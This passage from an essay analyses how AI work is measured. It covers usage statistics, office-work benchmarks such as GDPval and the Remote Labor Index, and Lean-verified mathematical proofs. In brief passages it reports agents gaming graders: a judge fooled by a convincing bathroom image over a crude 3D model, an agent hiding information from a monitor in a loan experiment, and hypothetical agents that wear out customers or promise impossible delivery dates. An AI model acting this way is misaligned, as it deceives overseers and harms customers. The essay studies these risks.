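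Asking and doing made up equal shares of messages in July 2024, but by late June 2025 asking had risen to 51.6 per cent and doing had fallen to 34.6 per cent. At work, making decisions and solving problems was one of the two most common activities in every occupational group with at least two ranked activities. People making a decision usually care how it turns out, so much of this use probably serves outcomes, with a person deciding and acting.

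### Delegated and collaborative use

Anthropic (2026) counted artifacts directly in the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. A classifier found an artifact in 93 per cent of conversations in the chat app and in Cowork, a product for longer jobs. The figure is high partly because Anthropic counts any main output as an artifact, including an explanation or advice. About a third of conversations produced written work such as documents and presentations, and about a sixth produced code or other technical work.

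The timing of some requests suggests what outcome users wanted. Tax-related conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on 16 April. These users presumably wanted to file their returns on time, whatever output Claude gave them.

Anthropic also separates delegated use, which it calls automation, from collaborative use. In delegated use, people hand over a task in a single instruction, such as "translate this document", or with a few corrections along the way. In collaborative use, they learn something, work through a task with Claude or get feedback on their own work. Collaborative use made up 53 per cent of conversations on Claude's chat service in February 2026, up from 52 per cent in November 2025, according to a summary of the March edition by the marketing news site PPC Land. In the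 January edition, Anthropic found that delegation still dominated in the API, which developers' own programs use to call Claude.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that experienced users were 8.7 percentage points less likely than new ones to simply hand over an instruction. Usage also varies by product. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, but the median session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained a single human prompt. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decided for itself, Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher. Anthropic attributes about two-thirds of the gap to people delegating more of the same kinds of work. A gap of 0.26 points remained when both groups used the Sonnet model, so the difference isn't only due to Claude Code users choosing more capable models.

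A task that a user delegates, like the sales email mentioned earlier, can be either an output or an outcome task. The same is true of a task the user and the AI system work on together. For example, a user who works out each message of a pay negotiation with Claude still succeeds only if the employer agrees.

### The user's goal and the AI's action

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring the use of artifacts to serve a user's wider goal. It analyzes about 100,000 US conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. GPT-4o labelled the user's goal and the AI's action separately in each conversation, using the 332 "intermediate" work activities in O*NET, which are broader than O*NET's task statements. Either could have several labels.

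If a user asks for help with a faulty computer and the chatbot suggests fixes, the user's goal is "Resolve computer problems", while the AI's action is "Advise others on the design or use of technologies". If the user asks it to correct the spelling in a research paper, the goal and the action are both "Edit written materials or documents".

The goal and the action shared no labels in 40 per cent of conversations. In 96 per cent, more labels applied to only one of them than to both.

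In the faulty computer example, the advice is the output, and the working computer is an outcome that the user brings about by following it. But the 40 per cent figure also includes some mismatches that come from the labelling rules. GPT-4o was instructed to label a user who wants information about a product as researching it, which is a different activity from providing the information. The labels can therefore differ even when the user wants only the facts that the chatbot supplies. Conversely, the spelling example counts as a match even if the author mainly wants a journal to accept the paper.

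The labels are also noisy. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of human raters averaged about 0.51, and GPT-4o's agreement with them was about 0.40. Random mistakes would tend to make goals and actions look more different than they are. The study is good evidence that people often use AI's work as one step towards something else, but it doesn't show how often that something else is an outcome.

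Tomlinson and colleagues also estimated whether the chatbot had completed the user's task, but their classifier saw only the conversation, so the estimate could not account for what happened afterwards, such as whether a user's computer worked. Chatterji and colleagues judged satisfaction from the user's next message, which may come before the user has tried the advice. Both studies in effect grade the AI as if every task were output-specified.

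### Requests follow capability

People mostly ask for things they expect to get. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT better image generation in spring 2025, requests involving images and other media spiked, then settled at a higher level than before. Their share of messages rose from 2 per cent to just over 7 per cent over the year. Many people presumably wanted images before then, so an estimate of demand based on 2024 records would have been much too low.

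The same could be true of outcomes. Few shop owners would have asked ChatGPT to run their shops in 2024, because it couldn't. The lack of such requests is very weak evidence about whether owners would hand over the job to a system that could do it well.

Requests can also disappear from a usage record because people take them elsewhere. Technical help fell from 12 per cent of ChatGPT messages to about 5 per cent in a year. Chatterji and colleagues suggest this may be because programmers moved to coding agents and the API, where AI has much more freedom to act. Anthropic's ratings of agent actions cover some of that traffic, but they measure risk and autonomy rather than what customers wanted.

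ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025. This is strong evidence that people find artifacts and advice useful, but not that they would turn down the outcome if someone offered it.

### How professionals hand over a long task

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by asking people how they would delegate a large project. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to write two specifications for a long project, one for a human colleague and one for an AI system.

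The participants gave colleagues a "compass", meaning a goal, the reasons for it and room to decide how to reach it. They gave the AI "railway tracks", meaning detailed instructions intended to prevent any deviation. They expected the AI to take requests literally, miss the intent and continue when it should stop. They also gave the AI far more background material than they gave colleagues, because an AI can read thousands of files and colleagues have limited attention.

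One participant's project was to explore a new product based on real-time AI-generated content. This was an outcome task because success included convincing the relevant teams to invest in an idea and leaving them confident and excited about it. The participant gave the AI everything in the colleague's specification and added rules, such as checking in at least once a day, asking when uncertain and never making assumptions. These rules restrict how the AI works, but success still depends on what the teams decide, so even a very detailed specification can describe an outcome task.

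Participants said their ideal AI would combine a colleague's critical thinking and agency with an AI's efficiency. They wanted it to question unclear goals before starting work, and they liked not having to motivate it or manage a relationship with it. This suggests that they wrote such restrictive rules because of what they thought current systems lacked, and that they might give better systems more freedom. But the 16 early adopters are a small and unusual group, and they never ran their specifications, so they didn't find out whether the AI needed all those rules.

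Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and asked what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half hoped for meaningful work alongside AI or for new opportunities, and just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs; respondents could mention both. About 30 per cent worked in computing or mathematics and only 12 per cent were women, so their hopes may not be typical.

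### Paying for text and paying for results

Prices could reveal demand that doesn't show up in requests, because buyers may pay extra for an outcome they care about. But AI work is most often metered in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads or writes, and the number of tokens mostly reflects what an artifact costs to make. A one-line warning about two drugs that don't mix could easily be worth more than a long website. In Anthropic's records, work conversations about marketing managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens as those about editors' tasks, and marketing managers earn roughly twice as much. But conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much.

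Some companies that sell AI customer-service agents charge for each case the agent resolves, so their revenue depends on an outcome and on how the contract defines "resolved".

A hypothetical contract pays the seller $1 per resolved case. Of 100 customers, the seller's AI agent can solve the problems of 60. Of those, 30 say their problem is solved and 30 leave without saying so. The remaining 40 need a human employee. The agent can transfer them immediately, or it can make the employees so hard to reach that 25 of the 40 give up.

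| What the agent does with hard cases | Problems the agent solves | Pay if customers must confirm | Pay if leaving also counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes them on immediately | 60 | $30 | $60 |
| Makes employees hard to reach | 60 | $30 | $85 |

If a case counts as resolved when the customer leaves, the seller earns $25 more by wearing customers out. If the customer must confirm the resolution, the seller loses that gain but is paid for only half of the cases it solves, which gives it a reason to pester customers for confirmation. The contract could instead count a case as resolved if the customer doesn't return with the same problem within a month. That is closer to what the buyer wants, but it would also count cases where the customer didn't return because they had switched to a competitor.

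Who judges the cases also matters. A seller whose own AI model judges them has a reason to make it lenient, while a buyer who judges them can save money by being strict. The two sides could agree to have an outsider check a random sample.

The way an AI system is priced is only a rough guide to how much buyers want outcomes, because it mainly reflects who bears the risk of failure and whether the two sides can agree on how to measure the outcome. A buyer who pays per resolution clearly cares about the outcome, but one who pays a fixed fee per employee may care just as much, in the same way that people who pay their lawyers by the hour still want to win.

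The contract's incentives apply to the seller first. They also affect the agent's behavior if the seller trains it on paid resolutions or keeps whichever version earns the most. If the seller instead trains it on supervisors' ratings of its replies, the agent is like the business advisor trained to imitate a supervisor.

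## Tests that compare AI deliverables with professionals' work

In several large tests, professionals compare a deliverable from an AI system with one that a person produced for the same job. A deliverable is an artifact that a client or employer would pay for. The professionals judge it much as a supervisor can rate a document before anyone has acted on it. Their judgments are the most direct evidence on whether AI can produce useful artifacts.

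### GDPval

GDPval, the OpenAI test that came up earlier for its rule about digital occupations, covers many kinds of office work. Patwardhan and colleagues built and ran it in five steps:

1. They picked the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP.
2. Within those sectors, they chose 44 high-earning occupations that met the 60 per cent cut-off for digital tasks.
3. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished deliverable.
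4. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times.
5. For a subset of 220 tasks, professionals from the same occupation ranked unlabelled deliverables from people and AI models.

The tasks take an expert about 7 hours on average, but half of them take 4 hours or less. Brand and Burnham (2026) describe a few in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI. In one, a private investigation firm needs a report on an insurance claim, compiled from two field investigators' reports. In another, a government agency has to answer an email about a savings plan.

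When GDPval launched in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, produced deliverables that matched or beat the professional's in 47.6 per cent of cases. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent, with 60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties. Hindsight may explain a small part of the gain. Brand and Burnham point out that about 5 per cent of the tasks are set at a date that has since passed, such as an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model with web access can now look up what happened.

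A newer result compares AI models only with one another. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a September post from a firm that tests AI models, puts GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the firm's own version of GDPval. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means a judge would prefer Sol's work about 56 per cent of the time. Astra beats Sol on the firm's overall index. Its lower GDPval rating may simply be because it did less work on each deliverable, as it took 24 turns per task while Sol took 45. When Brand and Burnham reviewed the firm's version, it didn't use the professionals' deliverables, so its ratings can't update the 74 per cent figure.

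Appearance affects the scores too. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on the layout of documents and slides, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work more carefully, including by converting its files to images and looking at them before submitting, graders preferred its deliverables 5 percentage points more often.

### What 71 per cent agreement implies

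Two human graders who judged the same GDPval comparison agreed 71 per cent of the time. Picking winners at random would have produced 50 per cent agreement.

Suppose, as a simplification, that there are no ties, that one deliverable in each pair really is better, and that each grader independently picks it with probability *p*. Then

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.71

which gives *p* ≈ 0.82. Under these assumptions, a model that outdid the professional on every single task would still score only about 82 per cent, because the graders would pick the wrong deliverable the rest of the time. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74 per cent may therefore be closer to the top of the scale than it looks.

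Some of the disagreement among graders is probably about taste, since two managers can want different things from the same report. In those cases, there is no right answer for the graders to miss. Unlike the validity of a proof, the quality of a sales presentation depends partly on who grades it. Making the presentation is still an output task, but its *f* is less settled.

The overall score is much steadier than any single verdict. Patwardhan and colleagues collected 1,980 comparisons for each model, nine per task, so random errors mostly cancel out, but any biases the graders share remain. The graders may also have recognised some of the unlabelled models, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

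Other experts re-examined GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the professional's, and in 23 per cent of their ratings they judged the model's to be better. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29 per cent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3 per cent that were catastrophic, which covers errors such as insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis.

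### The time it takes to check

GPT-5 finished GDPval tasks about 90 times as fast as the experts, but most of that advantage disappears if somebody has to check the work. An expert needed 404 minutes for an average task in the 220-task subset, and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and beat the professional 39 per cent of the time. If the expert reviews one attempt and redoes the task from scratch in the other 61 per cent of cases, the average time is

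4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

which is only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5 per cent of the time, the expert would have been better off not using the model. A model that won 60 per cent of the time at GPT-5's speed would bring the average down to about 275 minutes.

This calculation understates the benefit of using AI because it assumes that an expert can't repair a weak draft. But it also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which would reduce the benefit and which Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge can be very high in some fields.

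### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for clients on the online marketplace Upwork, whereas GDPval's professionals wrote their tasks for the test. The projects include making a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds from photographs, and arranging a song for a particular list of instruments. The freelancers took a mean of 28.9 hours per project and a median of 11.5, and charged a median of $200.

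An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, then submits a deliverable. Three evaluators compare it with the freelancer's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as satisfying the brief at least as well. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed more than 94 per cent of the time. That sounds far better than GDPval's 71 per cent, but almost every project failed at launch. If two evaluators had each approved a random 2.5 per cent of the deliverables, they would have agreed on

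0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.95

or about 95 per cent of them. The evaluators clearly agreed that most of the work was not good enough. The figure is much weaker evidence that they agreed on which projects passed.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% |

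The October 2026 score comes from Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations. GPT-6 Astra scored 20.83 per cent, which is lower by one project in 240.

Fable 5's score was originally 16.1 per cent. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects, and the score would have been 14.6 per cent if Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects. The lower figure in the table is from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which the Center for AI Safety, the test's co-developer, published with the July results.

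Better models explain only part of the rise, because the agents' set-ups also improved. The first agents had one hour per project and computers that lacked much of the relevant software. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours and installed more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second AI agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work in response.

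Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 per cent in that round, about half of Fable 5's rate, so the choice of model matters even when the set-ups are similar. However, the budget limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, because Fable 5 costs more per token. On a $200 project, a client would save little if the full $150 were spent.

The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge in place of the human evaluators, after adjusting it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans passed 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no surface textures, but someone would have to open the model to notice. Training an agent on the judge's verdicts could reward more pictures like this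 one, so an agent can benefit from a grader's weakness even on an ordinary design job.

### Why the scores are so far apart

A third test, APEX-Agents from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Experts take about 2 hours per task on average. The agent works in a file system cluttered with duplicates and unrelated projects, and an AI model checks the agent's answer against a list of facts.

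In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led APEX-Agents with 30 per cent and the Remote Labor Index with 4 per cent. GPT-5.2 scored 71 per cent on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting, but only 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index at a medium setting. All three tests grade artifacts, so the large gap in scores needs an explanation.

One reason is that the tests require different kinds of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks, and APEX-Agents mostly of tasks with short text answers, while the Remote Labor Index has many animation, product design and architecture projects. AI models are generally weaker at visual work. Software added to the problem, because the agents worked on Linux computers, which don't run programs such as Photoshop, and had to use less capable alternatives. The early successes on the Remote Labor Index were mainly in sound effects, logos, reports and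 data retrieval, which need little of that software.

The tests also treat flaws differently. A GDPval grader picks whichever deliverable is better overall, so an AI model can win with a report that has a gap. A freelance client who ordered five animations will probably reject a delivery of only four. If a project has ten necessary parts and an agent has an independent 0.9 chance of getting each one right, it will complete the whole project only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent of the time. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a page on the test's methods, reports that 35.7 per cent of failures involved incomplete deliverables, such as missing files or videos that stopped early, and 45.6 per cent involved poor quality.

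Project length is a poor explanation for the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, though Brand and Burnham suggest it. The Center for AI Safety later found that success on the test did not fall as the human working time rose. Current models finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at things a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music. On GDPval, by contrast, models did win less often on longer tasks.

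Finally, test designers choose how hard to make their tasks, so the pass rates don't measure the share of the economy's work that AI can do. The experts who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks revised them to make them harder for AI models. On Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, a leaderboard with 122 public tasks, Opus 5.5 passes 43.4 per cent, about twice its rate on the Remote Labor Index. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, report a best score of 12 per cent on a test that covers fields such as chip design and cybersecurity. They ignore O*NET and shares of GDP because they expect AI's early revenue to come from a few valuable fields.

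### What the tests leave out

In GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, the agent gets one fixed request and submits its work once. It can't ask the client what they meant or show them a draft. Brand and Burnham also note that the tasks are not tied to any real company's policies or strategy. They expect AI systems to become more useful in practice as their scores on these tests rise, but they think even systems with very high scores would mainly change how professionals work. People would delegate more and spend more time planning and checking, as programmers with coding agents already do.

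Patwardhan and colleagues exclude tasks that need communication between people or a lot of tacit knowledge, which workers have but rarely write down. They also tested GPT-5 on requests shortened to 42 per cent of their original length, which left out details such as where to find the data, and it performed worse.

The Remote Labor Index excludes customer service and tutoring because they involve direct contact with clients. It also excludes search engine optimisation (getting a website to appear higher in search results), which is clearly an outcome task, because evaluators would have to wait to find out whether it had worked. The final 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, although the designers dropped some of the others for unrelated reasons, such as needing physical labour. The automation rate therefore applies to freelance work that someone can judge from the files alone.

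### Scoring the sale instead of the quote

In one GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The agent gets a price list, finds the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and produces a spreadsheet. A grader can assess the spreadsheet even if nobody sends it, but a test that scored outcomes would also need to measure what happened after the client received the quote.

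To score the sale, a tester would have to find out:

- whether the client places an order, and how long to wait before counting the quote as a failure;
- the final price after negotiation, the cost of supplying the equipment, and whether the client pays;
- whether the client would have bought anyway, and what rival manufacturers offered;
- how much of the result was due to other people, such as a sales representative who phoned the client or a manager who approved a discount;
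- whether the equipment arrives on time and works, and whether the client orders again.

The third item is the hardest because nobody can see what the same client would have done with a different quote. The manufacturer could randomly send some clients an AI system's quote and others a professional's, then compare how often each kind wins the order. If the professionals' quotes won 30 per cent of orders and the AI's won 35 per cent, the manufacturer would need about 1,400 quotes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. By comparison, a GDPval grader takes less than two hours, on average, to review a deliverable.

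The tester also has to decide which outcome to score. In a made-up case, the equipment costs the manufacturer $80,000 to supply. A quote of $100,000 has a 30 per cent chance of winning the order, so its expected profit is 0.3 × $20,000 = $6,000. A quote of $90,000 has a 50 per cent chance, so its expected profit is 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000. The agent should therefore quote $90,000 if it is scored on orders won and $100,000 if it is scored on profit. GDPval avoids this choice by giving the agent a price list.

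An agent scored on the orders it wins would also gain from promising a delivery date that the factory can't meet. An expert grading the quote might notice the false promise, but the order would still count as a success. Some tests, including CEO-Bench, score business results directly, though they have to deal with incentives like this one.

### Messier files and missing instructions

Newer tests still have models produce an artifact, but under more realistic working conditions. In AA-Briefcase, run by Artificial Analysis, models work on multi-week projects with many linked tasks and thousands of source files. HiL-Bench, run by Scale Labs, tests whether agents notice missing information and ask the right questions. The best model scores about 80 per cent on HiL-Bench, and GPT-6 Astra scores about 65.

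In *WorkBorne*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to produce realistic tasks automatically. Their system collects related files from the web, such as code, data and documentation. A language model picks some files as starting material and others as examples of the desired result, then works out what job would lead from the first to the second. For example, it paired a program for scheduling reviews of study material with a flashcard app. The resulting task was to adapt the scheduler so that the app shows each card at an appropriate time.

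The system produced 7,882 tasks with an average of 350 files each, compared with about two reference files per task in GDPval. Almost all the files are copies of files it had collected. The jobs are less authentic, because a language model inferred them and they may not be work that anyone needed.

Zhou and colleagues use the tasks to train models rather than to rank the best ones. Claude Opus 4.6 graded each attempt against about ten criteria, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 8 out of 10. Training on these attempts raised a fairly small open model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a separate test of command-line work, from 43.1 to 61.8 per cent. The method gives an output-specified task a much richer environment, but attempts are still graded on the finished work.

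Clients also leave things out of their requests because they don't know about them. In an example from *DAYJOB* (2026), Surge AI's own test of AI agents on tax work, a woman called Anna asked whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of her gains. It didn't mention that she would lose it if the sale slipped past about August 2027, a deadline she hadn't known to ask about.

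*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents TiGanEval, a test built around this problem. In the main example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks an agent to add a feature that retries the payment. The shop's records show that payments that time out have usually gone through already, so an agent that follows the instruction literally will charge customers twice.

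Each of the 64 tasks in software and research has five requirements, all of which the agent can discover by reading the project's files or running experiments. The first instruction covers at most two of them, and in 39 per cent of the tasks it covers none. The agent can question a simulated user and submit its work up to four times. After a failed attempt, the user learns of one consequence, such as a customer being charged twice, and sends a new instruction.

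Eight leading models had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with a complete one, and feedback from four submissions did not close the gap. Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needs, instead of following it literally, improved their scores by 16 to 34 points. The models often failed because they fixed the one problem the user had reported without looking for the rule behind it.

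The size of the drop partly reflects strict scoring. For submitted work *x*,

success = *r*₁(*x*) × *r*₂(*x*) × *r*₃(*x*) × *r*₄(*x*) × *r*₅(*x*)

where each *r* is 1 if the work meets that requirement and 0 if it doesn't. An agent with an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each requirement would succeed only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33 per cent of the time.

Liu and colleagues call the ability they measure "outcome alignment", but their formula is a case of *f*(*a*). They fix the five requirements before the agent starts, and a hidden program checks the submitted work against them. The simulated user's complaints can help the agent on its next attempt, but the consequences behind them, such as a shop losing a customer over the double charge, don't actually happen. They are descriptions written in advance for each way the work could fail. An agent that talked the user into accepting the double charge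 would still fail the hidden check.

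## Machine-checked proofs as output tasks

Experts who compared office deliverables in GDPval disagreed on nearly three in ten pairs. A proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step, can grade a mathematical proof much more strictly. Recent AI results in mathematics mostly rely on a proof assistant called Lean.

### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. The four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem both have formal proofs.

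Lean treats proving as a kind of programming. In many programming languages, every value has a type, such as whole number for 7 or text for "seven". In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of it is a term, or expression, of that type. Checking the proof means checking that the term has that type.

Take the claim that the square of an odd number is odd. In Lean, a number *n* is odd if there is a *k* with *n* = 2*k* + 1, and the claim becomes

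odd *n* → odd (*n* × *n*)

The arrow means that a proof must be a function. It receives a proof that *n* is odd, which consists of a number *k* and evidence that *n* = 2*k* + 1, and it must return a number and evidence of the same kind for *n* × *n*. Since

(2*k* + 1)² = 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1 = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1

the number to return is 2*k*² + 2*k*. If the author returned 2*k*² + *k* by mistake, no valid evidence could go with it, and Lean would reject the term.

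People and AI systems rarely write long terms directly. They use tactics, which are commands such as "simplify both sides" that Lean turns into a term. A faulty tactic can't get a false theorem accepted, because a small program called the kernel checks the finished term separately.

### Why the author doesn't matter

Once the statement is fixed, whether the kernel accepts the proof is a clear case of *f*(*a*). Anyone can run the check, no matter who wrote the proof. This suits language models. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues describe these models as increasingly good at mathematical reasoning but too unreliable for much research. The researchers tested agents that write formal proofs for open problems, so that the results can be checked without trusting the model.

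The kernel is software, so an agent could in principle exploit a fault in it. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean has had a "soundness bug", an error that can let a false proof through.

Lean's users took this risk seriously when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He had found it with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

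1. The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, as did several other checkers in different programming languages.

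A bug in one checker is unlikely to be in all the others too. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. All of them checked an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

These precautions leave an agent little to gain from tampering with the grader, but they don't limit what it does while searching for a proof. OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents at once for a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the computing cost at roughly $6–10 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company moved agents from other problems once this one looked promising. Computing power was therefore valuable,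 as in Minsky's example, but here people decided how to allocate it.

A valid proof also doesn't show where its ideas came from, since the kernel's result doesn't depend on their source. Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who was working on the same equations with Alpöge, told NPR he believes OpenAI was tipped off about their approach. OpenAI denies using their work.

### AlphaProof's training loop

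Developers can also use the kernel's verdict as a reward. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, is a well-known example. It took part in an attempt at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad that earned a silver-medal score, and *Nature* published the work in November 2025, according to Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. Its training repeats four steps:

1. **Translate.** A language model turns problems from ordinary language into Lean statements, millions of them in all.
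2. **Search.** A neural network proposes tactics, and Lean shows what remains to be proved after each one. A search program like the one DeepMind used for chess and Go spends most of its time on the promising lines. It tries to disprove statements as well as prove them.
3. **Check.** Lean accepts or rejects each completed attempt.
4. **Learn.** The network trains on the successful attempts, which makes it more likely to propose similar tactics. Harder problems then come within reach.

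For the hardest Olympiad problems, AlphaProof generated many variations on the problem and trained on those before returning to the original.

This is ordinary reinforcement learning, which taught the agent in the loan experiment to pass information through a monitor undetected. AlphaProof has much less opportunity to do anything similar, because its only actions are tactics, which affect only the unfinished proof, so it can't, for example, rent a server.

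The language model's mistranslations do little harm in training, because the result is usually still a statement that AlphaProof can prove or disprove, and it can learn from either. At the Olympiad, a proof of the wrong statement would have earned no points, so people translated the problems by hand.

### Three ways to check mathematics

Reports of AI's progress in mathematics often mix results that have passed quite different checks.

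| Check | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A program compares the final answer | FrontierMath | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| A kernel checks every step of a formal proof | The Riemann hypothesis | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Experts read a written proof | First Proof | Mistakes that no reader notices |

FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected version of Tier 4, compared with 90.2 for Claude Fable 5 and 73.2 for Claude Opus 5, so the test has almost no room left to measure improvement. It measures whether models find correct answers, which is a weaker requirement than proving that the answers are correct. In the grade-school problems described earlier, up to a fifth of the correct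 answers came with faulty reasoning.

First Proof is a set of ten research problems that require complete arguments. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that it is hard to establish whether such arguments are correct without expert review. Experts are scarce, which is one reason AI companies have turned to Lean.

The next table shows how far the checking of four prominent claims had got by late November 2026.

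| Claim | Formal proof | Written proof |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | Compiles | 166 pages, public |
| Yang–Mills theory exists (OpenAI, October) | About 1 million lines, public | 1,147 pages, not public as of the committee's verdict |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude, November) | 17 million lines, certified | A four-page note; the full text is not public |
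| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge, November) | Not fully checkable yet | 79 pages, public |

The first claim is that a fluid starting at rest under a smooth force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it. The official problem allows an outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge claim the same kind of breakdown without one, but Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that they have not yet released a data file needed to check a key step.

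Yang–Mills theory is part of the basis of particle physics, and mathematicians want to know whether it is consistent. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked that OpenAI's formal statement matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They did not claim to understand the written proof fully. The proof does not address the second part of the problem, which is about the masses of particles.

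Navier–Stokes, Yang–Mills and the Riemann hypothesis are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Clay considers a solution only after it has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. Winning the prize is an outcome task because it depends on what editors and mathematicians do with the proof. In September, Clay said the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review.

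### When the formal statement is wrong

The kernel compares a proof with the formal statement and has no way to check what the person who wrote the statement meant. Lean's rule for subtraction shows how the two can come apart. The natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no negative numbers, so Lean sets the result of a subtraction to 0 whenever the ordinary answer would be negative. That makes 0 − 1 equal to 0. Someone might then try to prove that *n* − 1 + 1 = *n* for every natural number *n*, which looks too obvious to need a proof. At *n* = 0, however, the left side is

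0 − 1 + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

and the right side is 0. The claim is false in Lean, and the author will find this out when every attempt at a proof fails. Adding the condition that *n* is at least 1 repairs it, and so does using integers, which include negative numbers.

A mistake that makes a false claim provable is worse, because the proof still passes the check. Suppose someone asks an AI system to find positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which 2^*m* − 3^*n* = 0. None exist, because a power of 2 is even and a power of 3 is odd. But if the formal version uses natural numbers, *m* = *n* = 1 is a solution, since Lean computes 2 − 3 as 0. The kernel accepts this proof, and a system rewarded for accepted proofs would learn to look for similar ones.

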